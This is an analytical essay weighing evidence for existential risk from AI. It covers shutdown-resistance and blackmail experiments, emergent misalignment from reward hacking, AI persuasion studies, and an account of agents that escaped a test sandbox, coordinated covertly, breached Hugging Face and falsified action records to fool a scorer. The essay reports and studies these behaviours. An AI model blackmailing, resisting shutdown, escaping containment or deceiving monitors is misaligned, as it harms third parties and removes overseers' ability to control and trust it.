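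Some systems in ordinary use had the same fault. A healthcare screening system from 2019 used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than white patients with fewer chronic illnesses. This did harm, but the system had no plan to stop people from correcting the measure.

Hadshar found the evidence weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training and departs from it later. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. All the examples she found came from demonstrations, and none had caused harm outside them. Researchers could see only what the systems did, so they couldn't tell whether a system had learned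 the wrong goal or merely a crude habit.

Hadshar considered the theoretical argument for AI power-seeking relatively strong but knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. Some language models had produced text about wanting power or wanting to avoid shutdown, but they might only have been imitating text from their training. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none. The six researchers she interviewed all worked on existential risk from AI, so the review didn't sample sceptical opinion. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that she put about 60% of her weight on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, but said she was "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

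Thorstad argues that the old examples are a poor guide to modern language models. A simple agent rewarded for opening chests with keys may start collecting keys for their own sake, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. He also tried a scenario from Stuart Russell's book on AI, telling GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o replied that it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

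The answer shows that a modern system can interpret instructions less literally than the boat-racing agent did. But a model can describe the right action and then take a different one. Hadshar declined to treat a model's stated desire for power as evidence that it would seek power, and the same caution applies to a stated refusal. Better evidence comes from giving models a task, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave.

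### Experiments on models that can act

Anthropic ran such an experiment on 16 leading models from several companies and published it in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model worked as an email assistant at an invented company. In one version, its instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical but attempted it anyway. When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the models almost always just did their work.

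Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic's researchers largely agreed. They had deliberately left the models few options besides failing or doing harm, and had put the useful secret where no model could miss it. They also knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that tests make models look safer than they are, but the evidence is weak because the researchers didn't control which runs the model considered real.

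Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Models worked through simple problems on a computer and then received a warning that the computer would soon shut down. Several interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, in up to 97% of runs in some conditions. Some did so even when instructed not to. The rate depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions.

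Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the models they tested stopped resisting. That is good news about those models, and it counts against the idea that they have a deep desire to survive. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on such a desire. A system that avoids shutdown only because it has a task to finish is doing roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

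The researchers supplied the goal in both experiments, so neither shows how a system would acquire an unintended goal. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied that step in the Anthropic paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about cheating on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

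This setup was also artificial, because the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating and told the model about this beforehand. The wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of system it was, as well as a trick for passing tests. This fits Thorstad's view that training can shape a system's values broadly, but here a small fault in training made those values worse.

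Hadshar's finding that there was no public example needs updating. Models have since acted against people's wishes to avoid replacement or shutdown, at least in staged settings. Incidents in 2026 involved real systems and are harder to dismiss as staged. None of the three experiments shows a model accumulating resources over months or trying to control people in general. Blackmailing one executive to avoid being replaced is much closer to the bank robbery in Thorstad's example than to world domination.

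### Why no step gives a probability of takeover

The support for the argument gets weaker towards the end of the route:

| Step | Best support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An AI acquires an unintended goal | Experiment, and some systems in ordinary use | Whether such goals would be extreme and survive testing |
| Resources and continued operation would help it | Proof, for idealised agents | How closely trained systems resemble those agents |
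| It acts against people's wishes to secure them | Experiment, in staged scenarios | How often such situations arise, and how much power it would seek |
| It overcomes human resistance | Analogy, such as humans' effect on other species | How capable it would be, and how people would respond |
| Humanity permanently loses control | Argument only | Whether people could recover |

The three-in-four figure is the share of imagined goals that would lead an AI to resist shutdown, not the probability that a real AI will do so. Turning it into a forecast would require knowing how often real training produces each goal, because developers don't draw goals at random. The theorems would still hold even if none of the systems developers built resisted being switched off.

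The experimental rates were measured in real systems, but only in situations that researchers designed to bring out bad behaviour. If AI systems carried out a billion tasks a year, one task in a million resembled the blackmail scenario, and the systems misbehaved in 96% of those, there would be 960 blackmail attempts a year. If only one task in a trillion resembled it, there would be about one attempt every thousand years. Nobody has measured how common such situations are, and even 960 successful blackmails would not amount to a takeover.

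Reassuring results have similar limits. If a model behaves well in all of 100 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour in that scenario could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that recognises tests might also behave well only during them. According to Tarsney, instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and no laboratory can safely reproduce that condition. Forecasters who accept all the theorems and experiments still have to guess whether such a system would try to take over and whether anyone could stop it.

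## Persuasion as a route to catastrophe

An AI system acting to avoid being shut down might be able to talk the people who could stop it out of trying, so it might not have to overpower them. Geoffrey Hinton suggested something like this on Newsnight in September 2026, when the presenter asked how AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he said it wouldn't need to act in the real world, because it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people".

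Hinton didn't explain how chaos would lead to extinction. According to NDTV Profit, he went directly to viruses and cyberattacks, which require more than communication. The strongest reading of his remark is that an AI system able only to communicate could cause an existential catastrophe by changing what people believe or do. A weaker reading is that persuasion would make other routes easier, for example by delaying the response to an attack. The weaker claim is more plausible, but a forecaster who accepts it shouldn't add a separate probability for persuasion, because persuasion already affects the probabilities of the other routes.

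### Whom an AI would have to persuade

Published accounts describe at least four versions of this danger, and they require very different numbers of people.

An AI might manipulate a few people in key positions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could greatly influence world affairs, especially where power is heavily concentrated. The paper compares such an AI to an intelligent adult who convinces a child to act against the child's interests.

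According to the same paper, an AI could also use social media to sway public opinion and therefore elections. This would lead to an existential catastrophe only if voters, or the governments they chose, gave up human control in a way that no later election could reverse.

A third possibility is that a rogue AI recruits human helpers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that it would need people to act for it in the physical world until robots are as dexterous and common as humans. These helpers wouldn't have to share its aims or even know them. The AI could also look for unusually persuadable people, so how well it persuades the average person might not matter much.

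Finally, AI could erode society's ability to respond to danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of views about where AI is heading, describes manipulation systems that reliably override human judgement and values, leaving people as passive consumers of culture. This could happen without any AI planning it, because companies profit from systems that hold people's attention.

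Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that AI will be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. If he is right, some of these dangers could arrive before the superintelligence that Hubinger worries about.

### Tests against debaters and canvassers

Altman's prediction has partly come true, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that tried to change their mind, without knowing which it was, and rated the statement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about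 something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

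The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

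The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. Of the participants who had opposed a statement beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person came from.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. Claude persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did, and its donors gave larger amounts.

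### What makes a model persuasive

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI models wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the experiments, groups that made more claims were more persuasive. The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it supplied more arguments than a person has time to type.

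This explanation makes it doubtful that persuasiveness will keep rising in the same way. Models already write faster than anyone can read, so extra speed won't make them more persuasive. Better arguments still could, and so could speech or video, which these experiments didn't test.

An earlier and larger study also found that supplying information was the best strategy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, using eight strategies that included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

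Researchers estimated that training a model with ten times more computing power would make it just 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by using a second model to pick its most convincing replies. Safeguards at the biggest AI companies therefore wouldn't stop other people from building persuasive AI.

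Giving a model details such as a person's initial opinion, age and politics added only 0.4 points on average. Hinton expects such information to help more. Storyboard18's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots* reports an interview in which he said that AI would become better than people at emotional manipulation and already beats them when both can see the target's Facebook page. The 2025 result counts against a large effect from a short profile, but a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year would know far more than these models did.

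More persuasive models were often less accurate. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Its listeners may not have noticed the difference. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

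### What a 13-point shift means

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 53, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 points and the rest didn't move. It isn't the percentage of people who changed sides. The difference matters for recruitment, which depends on the few people who move furthest.

Most of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg's team recontacted participants in the 2026 opinion experiments five to ten months later, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

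The donations are better evidence of what people will do, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, and most people approve of helping children. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

None of these experiments asked anyone to do something dangerous, illegal or clearly against their own interests. Even for ordinary political action, changes in people's opinions are a poor guide to what they will do. The 2026 paper cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to act. A forecaster therefore can't use the 13 points or the 21p to estimate how many people would help an AI hurt others. Researchers can't ethically test that directly, so the lack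 of evidence that people would help isn't very reassuring.

### From one conversation to public opinion

The participants were paid to talk to the AI, but an AI trying to sway a whole country would first have to get people's attention. Suppose 2% of a country's adults have a conversation like those in the experiments. If it moves each of them by 13 points, the national average moves by 0.26 points. Ten months later, when each person's shift has shrunk to 1.9 points, the national shift is about 0.04 points. To move the average by five points, the AI would need to talk to 38% of all adults shortly before the vote.

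Social media posts reach more people than conversations with AI do, but they are less persuasive. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message the model had written. Campaigners on the other side could also use AI, and their messages might cancel much of the effect. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so public suspicion of AI is a weaker defence than people might expect.

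Getting people's attention is much less of an obstacle for an AI they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 40% of adults in the same country used one assistant, and slanted answers moved each of them by only two points, the national average would move by 0.8 points, three times as much as in the campaign. Such a small effect on each person would also be hard to notice, although outsiders could detect the slant by asking the assistant the same questions many times.

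A shift of that size might decide a close election. But the winners would still face courts, a legislature, rival parties and another election, so the AI would have to keep influencing people for years while its opponents tried to expose it. The decay in the experiments suggests that the effects of a single campaign wouldn't last, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that people consult every day.

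### When only a few people matter

This arithmetic does not apply if the AI needs to persuade only a handful of people. A small average effect on the public would not protect against a system that convinced the one official whose approval it needed.

Institutions guard against this by requiring more than one person to agree. Suppose three people must each approve a dangerous decision, and an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one of them. Its chance of persuading all three is 0.8% (0.2³) if they judge independently, but 20% if the second and third simply follow the first. Officials who rely on the same AI system for advice could also make the same mistake, even if they never talk to one another.

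The AI might also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, 100 attempts would give it a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. But an early failure would probably alert people and make later attempts harder, so the overall risk depends heavily on whether anyone notices and reports that failure.

The same problem arises for an AI looking for helpers. If it contacted 10 million people and one in 100,000 agreed, it would have 100 helpers. But if one in 1,000 reported the approach, there would also be 10,000 reports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a failed persuasion attempt could reveal part of the plan, but suggests that an AI might find ways to reduce this risk. According to Egan (2026) in *Godfather of AI*, models have already tried to deceive real people, including one that used fake identities during a British government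 test.

Officials may be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, who were online volunteers talking to strangers. Officials have advisers and often know the subject well. But knowledge seems to help people resist only slightly. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Officials are also busy and may come to trust an assistant that has given them good advice for months, which could make them easier to persuade.

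*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that people could stop a dangerous AI at various checkpoints, for example by refusing it access to weapons or switching it off. It replies that this argument underestimates a superintelligence, which would by definition far surpass humans at persuasion and manipulation. But being a better persuader than any human doesn't mean being able to persuade everyone of anything, because how much greater skill helps depends on the task. A much stronger chess player nearly always wins, while even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child.

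Yudkowsky thinks persuasion is more like chess. In a TED talk quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he said that an AI could be "super persuasive" because nobody understands exactly how the brain works, so the brain is a great place to look for weaknesses. The experiments found no sign of such a weakness, since the models persuaded people best by giving them a lot of information. But these models weren't superintelligent, and the researchers had chosen the models' strategies.

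### No probability for this route

Nobody appears to have published a model or an expert estimate of the probability that AI persuasion will cause an existential catastrophe. Hinton's 10% estimate covers every way that AI might kill everyone, and he didn't say how much of it he attributes to persuasion.

The MIT FutureTech panel gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. That was the lowest figure in the chart Scribner published, and the highest was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. But the panel defined catastrophe broadly and didn't require any deaths. False information is also a different risk from persuasion, because an AI can persuade people with true claims.

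Erosion is especially hard to forecast separately because it would do harm mostly by weakening the response to other problems. In Carlsmith's model, if confusion and manipulation doubled the superforecasters' 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, their overall risk estimate would also double, from about 0.2% to 0.4%. Nobody has measured whether AI is having such an effect. It could even have the opposite effect, because, as Hackenburg's team points out, persuasion that relies on large amounts of information could leave citizens better informed if the information is accurate.

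In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers how much manipulation by a scheming AI would raise the chance that a key person makes a decision that weakens human control. Their answers averaged around 20 to 30 percentage points but varied widely. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster would also need to know how often such decisions come up, how likely an AI is to scheme, and how often a bad decision leads to catastrophe. For example, if a scheming AI added 25 percentage points to the chance of one bad decision, it would add 2.5 points to the risk of catastrophe if one such decision in ten ended in catastrophe, but only 0.0025 points if one in 10,000 did.

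## Incidents with real systems and knowledge inside AI companies

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned this, whereas in the laboratory experiments on blackmail and shutdown, researchers had built situations in which a model might misbehave.

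Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

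### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, intending each to work alone and without internet access. One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in a shared software store and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it put a request for help in a folder name.

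About 1,200 agents found this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

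They did this partly by finding previously unknown security flaws and partly by organising. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Others built shared tools, and after a case of mistaken identity some began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability couldn't have, however long it ran. But the organisation was often poor. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

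### Why they did it

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

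Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The same model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

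The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had computed. The attack didn't improve their scores. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This is the same fault as the boat-racing agent's, in a far more capable system, and it fits the instrumental convergence thesis fairly well. Two-thirds of the sample expressed an interest in credentials and infrastructure, which help with almost any task, so the agents need not have valued power. But several ended their own runs in experiments that could only help the other agents, often because they believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing. This is to be expected if continued operation matters to an agent only as a means.

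The agents' modest motive isn't very comforting, because they knew they were doing something they shouldn't. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task and carried on anyway. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

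### How much the test itself was to blame

OpenAI had given the agents many tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents involved, to be persistent and to work with other agents. That model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

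The usual safeguards weren't running either, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Both figures are OpenAI's own. It had also improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

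Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that people missed several earlier chances to stop this. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the software store after an outage, which erased the board. The leaders handling the outage didn't realise how significant the board was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

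The incident still matters despite these errors. A forecast of catastrophe has to allow for careless testing, since companies will go on testing stronger models under commercial pressure. But errors like these can be corrected. OpenAI paused some training, now requires monitoring for tests of its stronger models, and is training agents to stop when a task is impossible. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to lead to corrections, and that looks right in this case, although OpenAI made these corrections only after the failure had reached another company.

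### The distance from a lasting loss of control

The attack on Hugging Face was easy to end once people acted. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some agents posted a message that their stolen credentials no longer worked. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 19 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July.

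What happened inside OpenAI is more relevant to lasting control. Agents kept working there after the Hugging Face attack, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. That same day, without any human arranging it, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had got back onto the internet.

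The agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that appeared to do one thing while the agent ran something else. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, and there was very little sign that they were trying to deceive people, but investigators read the same transcripts and could be misled by them too.

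In a separate essay giving her personal view, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled how future AI was built. By then, governments and armies might depend on that AI.

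Cotra's 50% describes progress along a path of unknown length, not a probability, and the second half could be much harder than the first. A hidden group of agents would have to survive for months in a company that was now looking for it, and recruit each new model as it arrived. Cotra would reply that the agents OpenAI found barely tried to hide from people, so the ease of eventually finding them is weak evidence about agents that do try. She and a sceptic would disagree mostly about whether people can recover from a serious failure, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did.

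OpenAI wasn't alone. According to Insider.gr, a Greek news site that carried a Bloomberg article, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

### Whether this is what the sceptics asked for

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration wanted real demonstrations. One of their best cruxes was whether anyone would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

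The July incident meets part of that description. The agents acquired resources, including stolen credentials and the use of another company's computers. They didn't need to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already started thousands of them. People did switch them off. A sceptic can fairly say that the crux remains open, but the incident makes it harder to argue that harmful power-seeking happens only in staged experiments.

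How far the incident should move anyone depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If k is that ratio, a forecaster multiplies the odds of catastrophe by k:

| Forecast before | If k = 1.5 | If k = 3 | If k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median sceptic) | 0.18% | 0.36% | 1.2% |
| 20% (median concerned participant) | 27% | 43% | 71% |

The sceptics predicted that their forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if their crux occurred, which corresponds to a k of about 10. For the July incident, k should be smaller because the incident satisfies only part of the crux. A sceptic who always expected companies to have embarrassing failures and then fix them might put k close to 1, and so might a worried forecaster who had expected something like this. Even if both sides agreed on a k of 3, the gap between their forecasts would grow from about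 20 percentage points to about 43.

### Forecasts made after July

The best measurement of opinion before the July breach comes from the LEAP panel, which answered between 19 May and 10 June. Without any assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. In September, an article carried by Insider.gr described the breach and then used these figures to answer whether AI will kill us all, but they can't show how the panel reacted to the breach because they predate it. If the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same question to the same people again, the comparison will be far more informative than the October survey by Cybernews, which had no earlier round.

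For individuals, the clearest case is Paul Christiano. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and on 10 November he gave a public lecture in Toronto. His statements sound as if they contradict one another until one separates their outcomes and conditions:

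| Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | "meaningful risk" | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | very near term | Christiano |
| November | about 10% | AI takeover | next year | Constantin |
| November | "maybe 20 percent" | death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | within a year | Wilkins |
| November | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | if developers go as fast as they can | Wilkins |

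The first row is from *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the second from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and the others from *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026). The 20% can be higher than the 10% because it includes damage from a failed attempt. Christiano attached no date to the coin flip. If it also referred to the coming year, the 10% would imply that he gives the fastest course at most a 20% chance.

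He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. For AI to be a more likely cause, the lifetime risk p of dying from it has to exceed 0.25 × (1 − p), so p must be above 20%. That fits easily with his other figures.

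Christiano's 10% is much more alarming than Hubinger's because it covers one year instead of ten. It also covers takeover, which some or all of humanity might survive. He wrote in September that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk, so he had become more worried, but the size of the change is hard to establish because "meaningful" is not a number that can be compared with 10%.

Christiano's reasons are clearer, and the incidents are only one of them. He began with the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research, which he thought could take from several months to several years. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he argued that this might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also thinks that training by reward can encourage agents to seek power and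 hide what they are doing, and he cited the recent incidents as evidence that this is no longer just theory. Someone who doubts the rapid acceleration could accept everything he says about the incidents and still give a much lower estimate for next year.

Cotra gave no probability before or after, but she was unusually specific about what surprised her. She had expected a handful of agents to break out separately to steal answers. She was wrong about how many agents there were, whether they would communicate, what their goal was, whether they would sacrifice their own runs for one another, and whether they would try to alter records.

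### What staff know that others don't

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic began the public argument in September, had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private (IBTimes Australia). Mint reported that his post had more than 125 million views (*After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*). Samuel Marks, who works with Hubinger at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were more concerned.

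If Coxon is right, some executives' public estimates are lower than their real ones. His account is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it rests on something outsiders haven't seen, because he described how people feel without reporting what they know. The worries he listed, about self-improving systems that can hack anything and acquire real power, already appear in published arguments.

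The Hugging Face case is a better test because the private evidence later became public. From late May until OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, some people at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, while nearly everyone else did not know. The LEAP panel was making its forecasts when that period began. Cotra's experience also shows how much access can matter. She worked on AI risk full-time and had followed the public reports, but a few days with the transcripts overturned most of what she believed about the incident.

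But the people with the earliest access drew no such conclusion. One team saw the message board in May, another group traced an alert to it in June, and the tests continued. Private evidence helps a forecaster only if someone recognises what it means, and in a large company the person who sees it may not be the one making forecasts. Much of the advantage also disappeared in August, when the two accounts became public. Some things stayed private, such as details of how OpenAI had trained the main model. The investigators' remit did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

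Private evidence can also be reassuring. The hundredfold drop under normal operating conditions was private until OpenAI published it. Companies have more reason to publish reassuring results than alarming ones, so the unpublished evidence may be worse on average than the published evidence. Outsiders therefore have reason to raise their estimates a little, but they can't tell by how much.

### Low risk now and high risk within a decade

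Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes how they tested it and how dangerous they judge it to be. A company can rate a model's risk as low in its system card while people who work there forecast a substantial chance of extinction. The two can be consistent because the card covers a current model and the forecast includes future ones. Hubinger called the extinction risk from present chatbots low in the same exchange in which he gave his figure of more than 10%. The International AI Safety Report, whose chair Yoshua Bengio is also very worried about the coming years, found that today's deployed systems can't take control of humanity.

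Suppose a company releases one model a year for ten years. The first has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and the chance doubles with each new model. An honest rating of the first model's risk would be very low, but the tenth would have about a 5% chance of causing extinction, and the total for the decade would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who expects rapid progress in AI without matching progress in alignment will forecast a risk that starts low and rises in roughly this way.

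The rating still has some bearing on the forecast, because if companies keep producing models that behave well, that is evidence that their methods work. Hubinger gives this evidence limited weight because he doubts the same methods will work on superintelligence.

A rating also applies to only one model, usually with the safeguards that customers get. The main model in the July breach was never going to reach customers and ran without those safeguards, so even accurate ratings of every product OpenAI sold could have missed it.

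### Incentives, selection and disagreement

Staff at AI companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk. Their income depends on the company, which makes it awkward to call its work reckless. But saying that a technology might end the world can also make it sound worth investing in, and Coxon felt the need to say that the fear wasn't a marketing stunt. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

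Christiano said he joined the OpenAI board to reduce the danger from inside. Someone who expects others to build the technology anyway may reasonably believe he can do that, so joining doesn't undermine Christiano's warning. Wilkins disagrees, and thinks someone who truly believed the warning would be trying to shut the systems down. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* raised the more serious worry that ties to OpenAI had in the past led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter himself, to behave with low integrity. If so, such ties would probably lead Christiano to understate the danger, yet his November figures were high.

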